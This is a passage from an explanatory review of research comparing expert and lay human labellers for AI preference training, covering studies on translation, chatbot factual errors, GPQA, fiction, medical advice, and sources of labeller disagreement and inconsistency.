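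Combining tags with a few gold labels solves the problem. Given five drug comparisons with known answers, the pharmacist would usually get four or five right and a lay labeller none or one. The gold labels must cover the subject of the misconception, because all five people would do equally well on ordinary comparisons. Somebody therefore has to suspect in advance that drug questions are different.

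When there are no gold labels, a developer can use credentials instead. Raykar and colleagues let the user state in advance how accurate a trusted expert is likely to be, and their formula treats this as a record of imaginary past cases. If the developer credits the pharmacist with 95 correct answers out of 100, then after the 100 comparisons above the pharmacist's estimated accuracy is 85%, higher than the 75% that agreement alone would give. But after 1,000 comparisons of the same kind the estimate falls to 77%, because the real cases now far outnumber the imaginary ones. To keep the benefit, the developer would have to fix the pharmacist's weight on drug questions, whatever the other labellers think, or stop asking the other labellers about drugs.

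## Experiments in which experts and lay people judge the same work

The warfarin calculations assume that most lay labellers prefer the wrong answer and nearly all pharmacists prefer the right one. Researchers can check assumptions like these by comparing expert and lay judgements of the same work. The results depend heavily on the task, and one of the best-known early comparisons favoured the crowd.

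### Simple language tasks and translation

Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008), in *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?*, paid Mechanical Turk workers to do five language tasks: rating the emotions in a text, rating the similarity of two words, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, putting events in the order they happened, and choosing the intended sense of an ambiguous word. On all five tasks, the workers' labels agreed closely with existing gold labels from experts, and averaging the labels of a few workers was enough to match an expert.

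Averaging works here because any fluent speaker can recognise a sad sentence, so the workers' mistakes are mostly independent, as Condorcet's theorem assumes. The experts were probably more consistent, but they knew little about sadness that the workers didn't. A developer who hires lay labellers for this kind of task saves money and loses almost no expertise.

Researchers also used crowds to judge machine translation, and some studies supported the practice. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) gives two reasons to be wary of those studies. They used older translation systems, so their findings may not hold for better systems, whose mistakes are presumably harder to spot. They also compared the crowd with developers of translation software, most of whom aren't professional translators, so a crowd could match them without judging like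 an expert.

*Attaining the Unattainable?* (2018) describes a comparison from TraMOOC, a project on translating online courses, which involved 11 languages. For every language pair, crowd workers rated machine translations higher than professional translators did, both for fluency and for how well the meaning came through. The crowd workers also changed very little when they could correct the text. The paper notes that a claim of human-level machine translation, published the same year, relied on scores from "bilingual crowd workers". The team behind the claim gave no details of the workers' linguistic expertise and no agreement statistics.

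Leniency apparently raises some systems' scores more than others, so it can change how they rank. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) had professional translators score the top systems from the 2020 round of WMT, an annual translation competition, in two language pairs. The translators ranked the systems in a substantially different order from the competition's crowd workers, and they clearly preferred human translations to machine ones. Some automatic metrics (programs that score translations) outperformed the crowd workers.

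Some of this difference could come from the evaluation method rather than the translators' training. Freitag and colleagues had the translators mark individual errors with the full document in view, and *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* argues that people who see sentences in isolation miss errors that only show up in context. A crowd with better instructions might have closed part of the gap.

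The result for automatic metrics matters for preference training because a reward model does much the same job as a metric. Gehrmann's position paper *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) argues that existing metrics and reward models already often outperform non-expert raters, and that in such cases only the highest-quality labels can improve them further. If so, developers will gain little from buying more lay labels for these tasks, however many they buy.

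### Errors that a careful reader could catch

Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, tested whether judges notice false statements in a chatbot's answers. They took 40 questions that need no special expertise, such as how to deal with stress, and had GPT-4 write 12 versions of each answer. Some versions were correct. Others contained deliberate factual errors, or the spelling or grammar mistakes of someone still learning English. Each kind of answer came in two lengths, about 100 words and about 50. The researchers checked all the answers by hand and edited those in which GPT-4 had not made the intended mistakes.

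The crowd was 377 US workers on Mechanical Turk with long and nearly spotless records. They saw a question with two answers, waited at least 20 seconds, and chose the better answer or declared a tie. Another 20 judges, whom Wu and Aji call experts, did the same for 200 of the 5,280 comparisons. All 20 had at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country, but they weren't specialists in the topics of the questions.

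Wu and Aji converted the verdicts into Elo ratings, which are used to rank chess players. Elo is the Bradley–Terry formula on a different scale. A lead of 100 points gives an expected score of 64%, counting a tie as half a win. The last two columns of the table use the formula to show how often the correct 100-word answer would beat each of the others.

| Version of the answer | Crowd rating | Expert rating | Correct answer wins, by crowd ratings | Correct answer wins, by expert ratings |
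|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, about 100 words | 1091 | 1162 | – | – |
| One minor factual error | 1074 | 1137 | 52% | 54% |
| Several minor factual errors | 1032 | 1024 | 58% | 69% |
| Several major factual errors | 1025 | 892 | 59% | 83% |
| Spelling mistakes | 1041 | 1138 | 57% | 53% |
| Grammar mistakes | 1015 | 1108 | 61% | 58% |
| Correct, about 50 words | 970 | 1029 | 67% | 68% |

The crowd rated answers with several major factual errors nearly as high as correct ones, 1025 against 1091, while the experts rated the correct ones 270 points higher. The crowd penalised bad grammar slightly more than several major factual errors, and short answers most of all. The experts penalised short answers as heavily as the crowd did.

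The crowd's 59% is above 50%, so a reward model trained on enough of these labels would learn to prefer the correct answer when two answers differ only in accuracy. It may not when the wrong answer has another advantage, such as length. A long answer with several major errors would beat a short correct one 58% of the time by the crowd's ratings, but only 31% of the time by the experts'. Under the formula for pooled labels, experts would have to supply about 30% of the labels before the correct answer scored higher. Answer B in the warfarin example is likewise correct but shorter.

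This is good evidence of distortion but weaker evidence about expertise. A reader needs no medical training to object to one of the planted errors, which recommends ten cups of coffee a day for stress, along with "Floga", an invented combination of flute-playing and yoga. The experts spent about two minutes on each comparison and may just have read more carefully than the crowd. Their ratings are also less precise, because each version appeared in only about 33 of their comparisons. Small differences between expert ratings therefore mean little, though the 270-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

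Crowd and expert verdicts on individual comparisons agreed barely more often than chance would predict, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.08. Wu and Aji then asked for separate verdicts on accuracy, helpfulness and language. This significantly improved GPT-4's judging, particularly on facts, but it didn't significantly improve the crowd's, so asking people about accuracy evidently doesn't make them check it.

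Confident wording also makes errors harder to notice. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had several language models summarise news articles, describe products and write how-to guides. They gave the models hidden instructions to sound authoritative or hesitant, or to use complex or simple language. Workers from Prolific, a research recruitment platform, then marked whether each output contained particular kinds of error. The researchers themselves annotated 300 examples for each kind of error to estimate its true rate.

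The workers found fewer factual errors than the researchers, and they missed more when the text was assertive. They thought hesitant answers contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, whereas the researchers found fewer, apparently because the hesitant answers were shorter and made fewer claims. The researchers had written the hidden instructions and weren't specialists in the topics, so their labels are an imperfect standard, as they acknowledge.

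An earlier part of the study suggests how this happens. Hosking and colleagues included answers to the wrong question as an attention check. Workers rated such an answer below the one beside it more than 97% of the time, so they were paying attention. But they also marked these answers down for factual accuracy, even though they were told to judge the facts regardless of the question. The researchers suspect that people form an overall impression first, and that it then affects how they judge the details. The workers still agreed well with one another on factual errors, scoring 0.64 on an agreement statistic similar to kappa, as they would if they shared a bias.

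Factual errors are even harder to detect from overall quality scores. A separate group of workers rated outputs from one to five by whatever criteria they thought important. Refusing to answer lowered these scores the most, and factual errors much less. Assertiveness correlated with quality at 0.68 (1 would be a perfect correlation), although good answers may sound more assertive. Training a model on such scores can therefore reward it for sounding confident. Experiments that train models on misleading approval test the effects.

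### Hard science questions

More careful reading wouldn't be enough for harder material. In 2023 Rein and colleagues published GPQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that specialists wrote so that the answers would be hard to look up. People who had or were studying for a doctorate in the relevant subject answered 65% of them correctly, or 74% after discounting mistakes that they clearly recognised in hindsight. Highly skilled people from other fields answered 34% correctly, although they could search the web freely and spent an average of more than half an hour on each question.

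Each question has four options, so guessing would score 25%. Corrected for chance as in Cohen's kappa, the specialists score 0.53 and the outsiders 0.12. These outsiders were better educated than most labellers and had far more time. But GPQA participants have to find the answer themselves, which is usually harder than choosing the better of two answers that explain their reasoning, so the outsiders' scores probably underestimate how well a clever outsider would do at preference labelling.

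GPQA is now more useful for measuring people than for measuring the best AI models. In 2023 a system built on GPT-4 scored 39%, slightly above the outsiders. Since late 2025, leading models have scored above 90% on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions that specialists tended to get right and outsiders tended to get wrong. Some questions may have leaked into training data and inflated those scores. Even so, developers can't assume that a specialist's unaided answer to an exam-style question is better than the model's. Expert labels are more likely to help with open-ended work, which has no answer key and where the model still makes mistakes that a specialist would notice.

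### Fiction

Literary quality has no objectively correct answer, so lay readers who disagree with experts aren't necessarily wrong. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) compared 28 writers from leading US graduate programmes in creative writing (Master of Fine Arts, or MFA) with 516 college-educated general readers. They preregistered the study, publishing their hypotheses and methods in advance.

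The MFA writers produced passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 well-known authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro did the same from identical instructions, which included 20 samples of each author's work. Readers then saw one human and one AI passage, without knowing which was which, and chose the better-written one. In separate comparisons, they also saw the author's original passage and chose the closer imitation. Three MFA readers and 19 general readers judged each of the 150 pairs on both questions and had to explain each choice in two or three sentences.

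Chakrabarty and colleagues found that the two groups had opposite preferences on writing quality. The MFA readers strongly favoured the human text, with an odds ratio of 0.13 (values below one favour the human text), and the general readers favoured the AI text, at 1.82. On style, the MFA readers again strongly favoured the human text, at 0.16, while the general readers had no clear preference, at 1.06.

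These odds ratios make the preferences look stronger than they are. They divide the odds of choosing the AI text by the odds of choosing the human text. With only two options, these odds are inverses of each other, so the ratio is the square of the ordinary odds. An odds ratio of 0.13 therefore means that MFA readers chose the AI text about 27% of the time, not the roughly 12% that ordinary odds of 0.13 would mean. The table gives all the results as percentages. The same conversion reproduces the researchers' published probabilities for the fine-tuned models in the last two rows. Kappa here is Fleiss' kappa, a version for more than two raters.

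| Comparison | MFA readers who chose the AI text | Kappa among MFA readers | General readers who chose the AI text | Kappa among general readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted AI, quality | 27% | 0.41 | 57% | 0.08 |
| Prompted AI, style | 29% | 0.58 | 51% | 0.10 |
| Fine-tuned AI, quality | 58% | 0.67 | 70% | 0.12 |
| Fine-tuned AI, style | 74% | 0.54 | 80% | 0.26 |

The kappa of 0.08 means that two general readers who judged the quality of the same pair agreed about 55% of the time, compared with 51% expected by chance. Two MFA readers agreed about 77% of the time. The general readers' labels contain a small, consistent preference for the AI text, which a reward model would learn, though a developer might take the labels for noise.

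The study's real judgements also show how pooling dilutes expert preferences. MFA readers made up 3 of the 22 people who judged each prompted pair, or about 14%. They strongly preferred the human writing, but when all the quality judgements are weighted equally, the AI text gets about 53% of the vote. MFA readers would have needed to supply about 24% of the labels for the pooled vote to favour the human writing.

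In the second part of the study, Chakrabarty and colleagues fine-tuned (further trained) 30 copies of GPT-4o, each on the complete works of a different living author. The MFA readers now preferred the AI text on both questions, with odds ratios of 1.87 for quality and 8.16 for style. General readers preferred it more strongly, with odds ratios of 5.42 and 16.65. Agreement among MFA readers rose for quality but fell slightly for style, from 0.58 to 0.54, although the researchers write that agreement increased.

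The change suggests what the MFA readers had disliked. Pangram, a program that detects AI writing, flagged 97% of the prompted texts but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Among the prompted texts, MFA readers tended to like a passage less when Pangram scored it as more likely to be AI-written, and clichés explained about 16% of this effect. General readers' preferences were much less closely related to Pangram's scores. After fine-tuning, clichés no longer explained a measurable part of the effect. The MFA readers were therefore probably responding to real features of the prose that most general readers either missed or didn't mind.

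One objection is that the 28 MFA readers had also written the human passages. They never judged their own, but people trained in similar programmes may share a taste, which would raise both their agreement and their opinion of one another's work. Loyalty to fellow writers can't be the whole explanation, though, because they preferred the fine-tuned AI's writing to their peers'. The before-and-after comparison is also imperfect, because the second part used 30 authors instead of 50 and one AI model instead of three. All three models are now old, and newer ones may write with fewer clichés.

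The fine-tuned models improved by learning from good writers' books, without preference labels, and lay readers liked their prose even more than the prompted prose. This is some evidence that, at least for style, a developer can avoid expertise loss by giving a model expert work to imitate and letting lay readers judge the results. But general readers' labels on the prompted texts alone would have nudged a model towards prose that MFA readers disliked.

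### Medical advice

Medical advice, unlike fiction, often has a right answer. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) asked five physicians and ten lay people to rate chatbot answers to 30 questions from AskDocs, a Reddit forum for medical advice. Three chatbots answered each question, and the raters didn't know which chatbot had written each answer. The physicians were mostly junior, and their fields included general practice, dermatology and radiology. The lay raters' average age was about 25, and half were still studying for a first degree.

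The two groups rated different qualities on scales from one to five, so their scores aren't directly comparable. The table gives the average ratings on six of the eight scales.

| Rating | ChatGPT-5 | Claude 4.1 Opus | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians: medical accuracy | 4.03 | 3.65 | 3.49 |
| Physicians: completeness | 4.19 | 3.24 | 2.98 |
| Physicians: potential harm (lower is better) | 1.69 | 2.03 | 2.04 |
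| Lay: trustworthiness | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| Lay: clear steps to take | 4.36 | 3.87 | 3.65 |
| Lay: ease of understanding | 3.83 | 4.03 | 4.20 |

Afolabi and colleagues conclude that physicians saw clear differences between the chatbots while lay people rated them all about equally well. The lay ratings are close for trustworthiness, where the averages differ by only 0.15, but not for whether an answer gives clear steps to take. There the lay averages differ by 0.71, more than the physicians' ratings for accuracy do, and the chatbots come out in the same order. So the lay raters could tell the chatbots apart, and to some extent they favoured the one the physicians thought best.

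The lay raters were less successful with individual answers. Across ChatGPT's 30 answers, the correlation between lay trust and physician-rated accuracy was 0.03, or almost none. It was 0.12 for Claude and 0.47 for Gemini, and only Gemini's was statistically significant. With 45 such correlations in the study, a couple would look significant by chance. The lay raters were also asked whether an answer sounded "reliable and believable", which measures how convincing it is, and they may have judged that well even where their ratings didn't match the answer's accuracy.

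The physicians were not a very reliable standard either. The ICC was 0.49 for the average rating of the five physicians and 0.50 for the average of the ten lay people. The usual formula for deriving one rater's reliability from a panel's gives about 0.16 for a physician and 0.09 for a lay rater. Physicians therefore agreed with each other more than lay raters did, but not enough for a developer to rely on one physician's rating.

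*MedArena* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) collected preferences from clinicians on a much larger scale. On the MedArena website, clinicians ask their own questions, see answers from two randomly chosen models, and vote for one. By November 2025, 357 users had submitted 1,571 votes on 12 models. The votes show how experts choose when nobody tells them what to look for, but they can't be used to measure a gap between experts and lay people because there was no lay group.

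Users gave a written reason for only 153 votes, and a language model sorted the reasons into categories. About a third concerned depth and detail, and about a fifth concerned accuracy and clinical validity. Some accuracy comments depended on expertise. For example, one user recognised a slide of brain tissue as typical of Alzheimer's disease and noticed that one model had described a feature that wasn't there. According to the abstract, clinicians mentioned clarity more often than accuracy, but in the results section accuracy ranks second, above clarity.

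Clinicians also tended to prefer answers with more bold text, even after Wu and colleagues accounted for differences in quality between the models. The answers they preferred were longer, with a median of 4,386 characters compared with 3,804 for those they rejected, but length didn't matter once the analysis included other features of style. The overall ranking of the models changed little after these adjustments.

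These results don't show that clinicians care more about detail than accuracy, because nine voters in ten gave no reason, and detail is a sensible reason to choose between two accurate answers. But the votes aren't a check on accuracy either. Wu and colleagues warn that persuasive wrong answers could win too many votes, even from clinicians. The average vote took two and a half minutes, but half took under 55 seconds. A pharmacist who votes that quickly might still catch the warfarin error, because the interaction is well known, but could easily miss a less familiar one.

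### When lay judgement is the right measure

Gehrmann argues that the labels used to train a reward model should reflect the preferences of its intended audience, and that developers should ask whether their raters have enough expertise. These requirements conflict when members of the public ask about drugs. A developer can choose between lay and expert raters by asking whether a lay reader can tell, from the answer alone, if it has the quality the developer wants.

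Lay readers can judge clarity, just as patients can judge the wording of the warfarin answer. On MedArena, however, clinicians had to guess what would be clear to patients. When clinicians asked for help communicating with patients or educating them, presentation and clarity made up 60% of the reasons they gave, though patients could have judged these qualities better themselves.

Lay readers can only partly judge usefulness. The AskDocs raters could see whether an answer gave them steps to take, but their ratings were only weakly correlated with physician-rated accuracy (−0.19 for ChatGPT, 0.11 for Claude and zero for Gemini). People who had followed the advice would know more about how useful it was, but labellers judge it before anyone has tried it. Lay opinion is therefore a good measure of usefulness only if someone else has checked that the advice is correct.

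Lay readers' impressions are a poor guide to factual accuracy and safety because they depend too much on how long and confident a text is. Readers who don't know the source language also can't judge whether a translation keeps the meaning of the original. In fiction, the right judge depends on the developer's purpose. Chakrabarty and colleagues treat general readers as broadly representative of people who buy books, so a company that wants to please book buyers should probably ask general readers. A company that sells an editing tool to novelists would do better to ask people with MFA training.

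Hiring experts doesn't settle every case where lay judgement fails. In some fields, such as psychiatry, experts disagree so often that the result depends on which expert the developer hires. Experts may also be poor judges of how an answer reads to someone else. ChatGPT's answers to the AskDocs questions tended to be harder for lay people to understand when physicians rated them as more accurate or more complete, with correlations of about −0.37 for both. Patients choosing alone might therefore steer the model towards simple answers that leave out something important, and physicians choosing alone might steer it towards thorough answers that patients can't follow.

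## Studies of agreement among lay labellers and among experts

When two labellers disagree about the warfarin answers, one of them may be wrong about the drug. They may also have understood the task differently, with one judging medical accuracy and the other judging tone, or they may want different things from a chatbot. Or one of them may have had no opinion and picked an answer because the page required one. Hiring pharmacists would reduce mistakes about drugs but do little about vague instructions or differences in taste. Developers will therefore overestimate how much expertise the labels lack if they treat all disagreement as error, but they will overlook errors if they treat it all as taste.

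### Ten causes of disagreement

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) read through disagreements between labellers to find out what caused them. They used two collections of labels, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, whose prompts come mostly from real chatbot users. In MultiPref, four labellers compared each of about 10,000 pairs of answers. In HelpSteer2, which has about 12,000 pairs, three to five labellers scored each answer from one to five, and the researchers treated the difference between the two answers' scores as a preference.

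Labellers disagreed about which answer was better on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, leaving out pairs where nobody had more than a slight preference. A version of Cohen's kappa that gives partial credit for near misses was 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2. The published version of HelpSteer2 excludes the pairs with high disagreement.

The researchers sorted the causes into four classes. The percentages add up to more than 100 because one disagreement can have several causes.

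| Class | Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear request | The request has more than one sensible reading | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Length | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Taste, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Whether safety justifies refusing | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Whether the model could have done the task | 4% | 4% |
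| Refusals | One answer complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Invented facts, broken output and other mistakes | 14% | 24% |

One user, for example, told the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server (a database program). In one answer the model described itself as a robust and scalable server, and in the other it displayed a command prompt and waited for instructions. Both are reasonable, and knowing about databases would not show a labeller which one the user wanted. Expertise can also mislead a labeller about how technical an answer should be. Someone who had overheard the phrase "Schrödinger's cat" asked what it meant. A physicist might well prefer the more technical of the two answers, which mentioned the Copenhagen interpretation of quantum mechanics.

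Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than mistakes, since over 75% involved factors such as length, technical level or an unclear request. This is probably right for general chatbot use, but it rests on the researchers' reading of each pair, because they didn't ask the labellers for their reasons. When three of the researchers independently classified 50 new examples from each collection, their kappa was just under 0.6, so identifying the causes is also partly a matter of opinion. Style and error are also hard to separate. A labeller who can't check a claim about ibuprofen may judge by length or tone instead, and an outside reader would then attribute the disagreement to style.

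Multiplying the rates together suggests that an error contributed to labellers' disagreement on 5% to 6% of all pairs in each collection. This isn't an estimate of how often labellers missed errors, because an error that everyone misses causes no disagreement for a study like this to examine.

Reward models trained on these labels treated contested pairs much like settled ones. One model, trained to predict HelpSteer2's combined scores, scored the two answers 1.57 points apart on average when labellers agreed which was better, and 1.34 points apart when labellers had strong preferences in opposite directions. The gap was 0.86 points when most labellers called the pair a tie. Training on every individual label instead of the combined one made the models more cautious about all pairs but didn't solve the problem. Zhang and colleagues found the same problem in language models that developers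 use as judges, which sometimes marked a system down for asking what an unclear request meant.

A chatbot trained on such scores will give one side's preferred answer as confidently as if everyone had chosen it. That may not matter when labellers disagree about the length of an answer about necklaces, but it is dilution when the losing side consists of the few people who noticed a mistake. Zhang and colleagues had more success with reward models that predict a range of scores, as Siththaranjan and colleagues had proposed. Such a model was 16 percentage points more likely than a standard reward model to rate a contested pair as more contested than a settled one.

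### Asking the same people twice

Some comparisons might be hard for everyone, however a developer asks about them. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, tested this on 720 comparisons from Anthropic's training data. The labellers were 33 graduate students in computer science, two per comparison. Each student judged the same material at two different times, once by scoring each answer from one to five and once by choosing the better answer and saying how much better it was. The instructions deliberately left "quality" undefined.

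Developers usually collect comparisons because they expect people to find them easier than scores. The students agreed about equally well in both formats, with a kappa of 0.40 for direct choices and 0.38 for the choices implied by their scores. But the badly disputed items mostly differed between the two formats. Their overlap was 0.25, on a scale where 1 means the same items and unrelated lists would give roughly 0.10 to 0.15.

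The students weren't very consistent with themselves either. A student's direct choice matched the choice implied by their own scores 60% of the time, counting "no preference" as a third option, which gives a kappa of 0.50. Dsouza and Kovatchev describe agreement across formats as weaker than agreement within one, but this is true only after they remove the disputed items. In the full data, students agreed with themselves across formats slightly more than they agreed with each other within one format. The researchers suspect that the two formats measure different things. The students may instead have changed their minds, which the study can't rule out because nobody did the same format twice.

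Other data do contain repeated ratings. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (previously titled *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem*), Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) used them to ask whether labels record preferences at all. They start from a 1964 finding by the political scientist Philip Converse that people surveyed months apart on the same political question often gave nearly unrelated answers. Many apparently had no opinion but answered anyway, perhaps to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes.

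Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish non-attitudes from constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever they happen to notice. They also set aside labels that reflect confusion about the task, such as a high score for a reply that only repeats the question. The remaining labels reflect genuine preferences, which should stay fairly stable over time and when the wording changes.

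In PRISM, a collection of ratings of chatbot answers, they found 683 cases where one person had rated the same or nearly the same exchange twice. The two ratings were at least 15 points apart in 136 of these, or 20%. Among the inconsistent cases, 44 involved exactly the same exchange, and the researchers sorted these by cause:

| Cause | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | An ordinary reply to "Hello", rated 10, 50 and 100 |
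| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, rated 87 and 54 |
| Confusion about the task | 4 | A reply that repeated the question, rated 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | A reply agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be good, rated 63 and 85 |

The categories are the researchers' interpretation. The researchers assumed, for instance, that nobody could have a real preference about a greeting. The ratings also make the problem look worse than it is for preference labels. Someone who can't decide whether a polite greeting deserves 50 or 100 may still prefer it to a rude one every time. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better.

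Whether one answer is clearly better can depend on the reader. A pharmacist reading the warfarin answers already has a view about ibuprofen, while a lay labeller may have to form one from their tone. If so, lay labels on such questions would be less stable as well as less accurate, but Ghafouri and colleagues did not compare experts with lay people.

### The 18.6% of harm labels that flipped

The same researchers studied PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were, from 0 to 100. Three pairs of prompts asked for the same thing in different words. For these pairs, 71% of people's paired ratings were within 15 points of each other and 17% were more than 30 points apart. One person gave 100 to a request about overriding a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a rewording of it.

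When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the less consistent half of the labellers, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half had rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average than the other half. If both halves rated similar numbers of prompts, removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about half that much, although the abstract gives 13.2 points as the effect of filtering.

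The flips show that many verdicts depend on whose ratings the developer counts. But the filtered verdicts may be no better, because the filter may have selected strict labellers rather than careful ones. Someone who rates every prompt between 90 and 100 can never give two ratings 15 points apart, so they will look consistent even if they barely read the prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves a reward model. They also found that demographic, political and psychological traits explained little or none of the inconsistency, so a developer couldn't easily screen for it when hiring.

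### Explaining a choice one didn't make

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested whether people notice when their choices are swapped. Fifty participants recruited through Prolific each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers and explained their choices. For four of the pairs, the explanation page showed the rejected answer and described it as the participant's choice. Participants failed to report 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four. One participant had chosen a sensible account of why Lucifer is called the morning star, but after the swap praised the other answer, which said that Lucifer is a planet, as "specific and accurate".

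The study raises doubts about using written explanations to check labels, because a labeller can produce a plausible reason for a choice they never made. It doesn't show that 91% of preference labels are arbitrary, since in normal labelling the system records the click and nobody swaps anything afterwards. Some participants may have noticed the swap but assumed they had misclicked, and 40% showed some awareness of the manipulation. The study is also a small preprint by a single author.

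Wu also trained reward models on Anthropic's data after flipping some of the labels at random. Flipping about a sixth of the labels halved the average score gap between chosen and rejected answers in a small model, and flipping about a third did the same in a larger one. But accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels flipped, so a developer who checks only accuracy might not notice the wrong labels.

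Flipping the labels on the 30% of pairs with the closest scores did much more damage than flipping those on the 30% with the widest gaps. Wu takes this as a warning because labellers are least sure about close pairs. But the experiment reversed every label on those pairs, whereas undecided labellers would pick the better answer about half the time.

### Why agreement isn't accuracy

When a question has a right answer and labellers choose between two options, one labeller must be wrong each time a pair of them disagree. Agreement therefore puts limits on accuracy. If two labellers agree on a fraction g of comparisons, their average accuracy must lie between

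(1 − g) / 2 and (1 + g) / 2

When labellers agree 73% of the time, roughly the rate OpenAI reported for InstructGPT, their average accuracy could be anywhere from 13.5% to 86.5%. At 95% agreement, the range is 2.5% to 97.5%. Higher agreement widens the range in both directions because labellers who agree could all be right or all be wrong.

To narrow the range, we have to assume something about how people make mistakes. If two equally accurate labellers err independently and are right more often than not, 73% agreement means that each is right about 84% of the time. The calculation fails if they share a misconception, and it doesn't apply when they disagree about taste.

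A developer can also increase agreement without improving anyone's judgement. Dsouza and Kovatchev removed comparisons where two students' ratings differed by at least three points, and kappa for the strength of preference rose from 0.43 to 0.72. They describe the remaining data as high quality, but removing disagreements is bound to raise agreement.

They also used small language models as labellers, counting the answer that each model scored as more likely text as its preference. The pairs of models they compared had kappas of 0.75 or more, well above the students' 0.43. Yet the models agreed with the students less than the students agreed with each other. The models probably agreed with each other because they were trained on similar text, and larger models might match people better.

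### Three psychiatrists and 360 answers

Experts can disagree for all the reasons lay people do. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) examined expert disagreement in mental health, where bad advice can lead to deaths. They wrote prompts in the voice of people with problems such as depression, psychosis, addiction and ADHD, varying how severe the problem was and how openly the person described it. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each produced 90 answers.

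In a 90-minute session, three certified psychiatrists discussed the scoring scales and practised on examples. They then independently scored all 360 answers from one to five on eight factors, without knowing which model had written which answer. Five was the best score on every factor, so a five for severity of harm meant the psychiatrist foresaw no harm.

| Factor | ICC for one rater | Krippendorff's alpha | Average score, A | Average score, B | Average score, C |
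|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | −0.203 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | −0.014 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | −0.001 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.067 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy | 0.204 | −0.024 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.062 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Practical next steps | 0.274 | 0.131 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
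| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.209 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

All eight factors have an ICC below 0.40, which is poor by a common convention. For boundaries (whether the chatbot makes its limits clear and advises professional help), only about 9% of the variation in scores came from differences between the answers. Averaging the three psychiatrists' scores raises the ICCs to between 0.22 and 0.56.

These figures make the psychiatrists look further apart than they were. Individual scores typically deviated by only about half a point. The ICC depends on how much the answers differ as well as on how much the raters disagree. Most answers seem to have been fairly safe, with harm scores averaging around four or above, so there was little variation between them, which lowers the ICC. The same three psychiatrists might have had a much higher ICC on a set that included more dangerous answers.

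The alpha for boundaries is negative because C used lower numbers than the others. If one rater gave every answer a four and another gave every answer a two, alpha would be close to −1, even though they never disagreed about which answer was better. The ICC for boundaries is slightly positive, which means that the psychiatrists had a weak tendency to rank the answers in the same order. This conflicts with Jafari and colleagues' statement that when one psychiatrist scored boundaries high, the others systematically scored them low.

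Differences in strictness matter less for preference training, because a strict psychiatrist and a lenient one can give identical preference labels. These differences do more harm when a developer uses the scores directly, for example to decide which answers are safe enough to show.

According to the abstract, the psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. The average deviation was 0.598 points for answers that risked supporting suicidal thoughts and 0.566 for those that risked supporting self-harm, compared with 0.461 for ADHD. Answers that risked reinforcing hallucinations had a slightly higher average than the suicide answers, at 0.602, but the six most disputed individual answers all concerned suicide or self-harm. The gap between suicide and ADHD is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is only about 0.14 points.

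### Whether they disagreed on principle

In interviews after the scoring, each psychiatrist described a different approach. Psychiatrist A first asked whether an answer could hurt someone, and mostly passed answers that avoided active harm. Psychiatrist B asked whether the person would go on to seek help, and failed a safe answer if it was so cold that the person would close the chat. Psychiatrist C cared most about cultural context and wanted the chatbot to say explicitly that it was an AI and not a professional.

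Jafari and colleagues conclude that the disagreement was principled and that further training or discussion couldn't resolve it without making someone abandon their clinical philosophy. The best evidence for this comes from the ratings on boundaries. C gave 92% of answers a two and explained that only an explicit reminder earned a high score, while A was satisfied if an answer recommended professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. C and A had different views about how a chatbot should behave, and longer practice wouldn't necessarily have changed either view.

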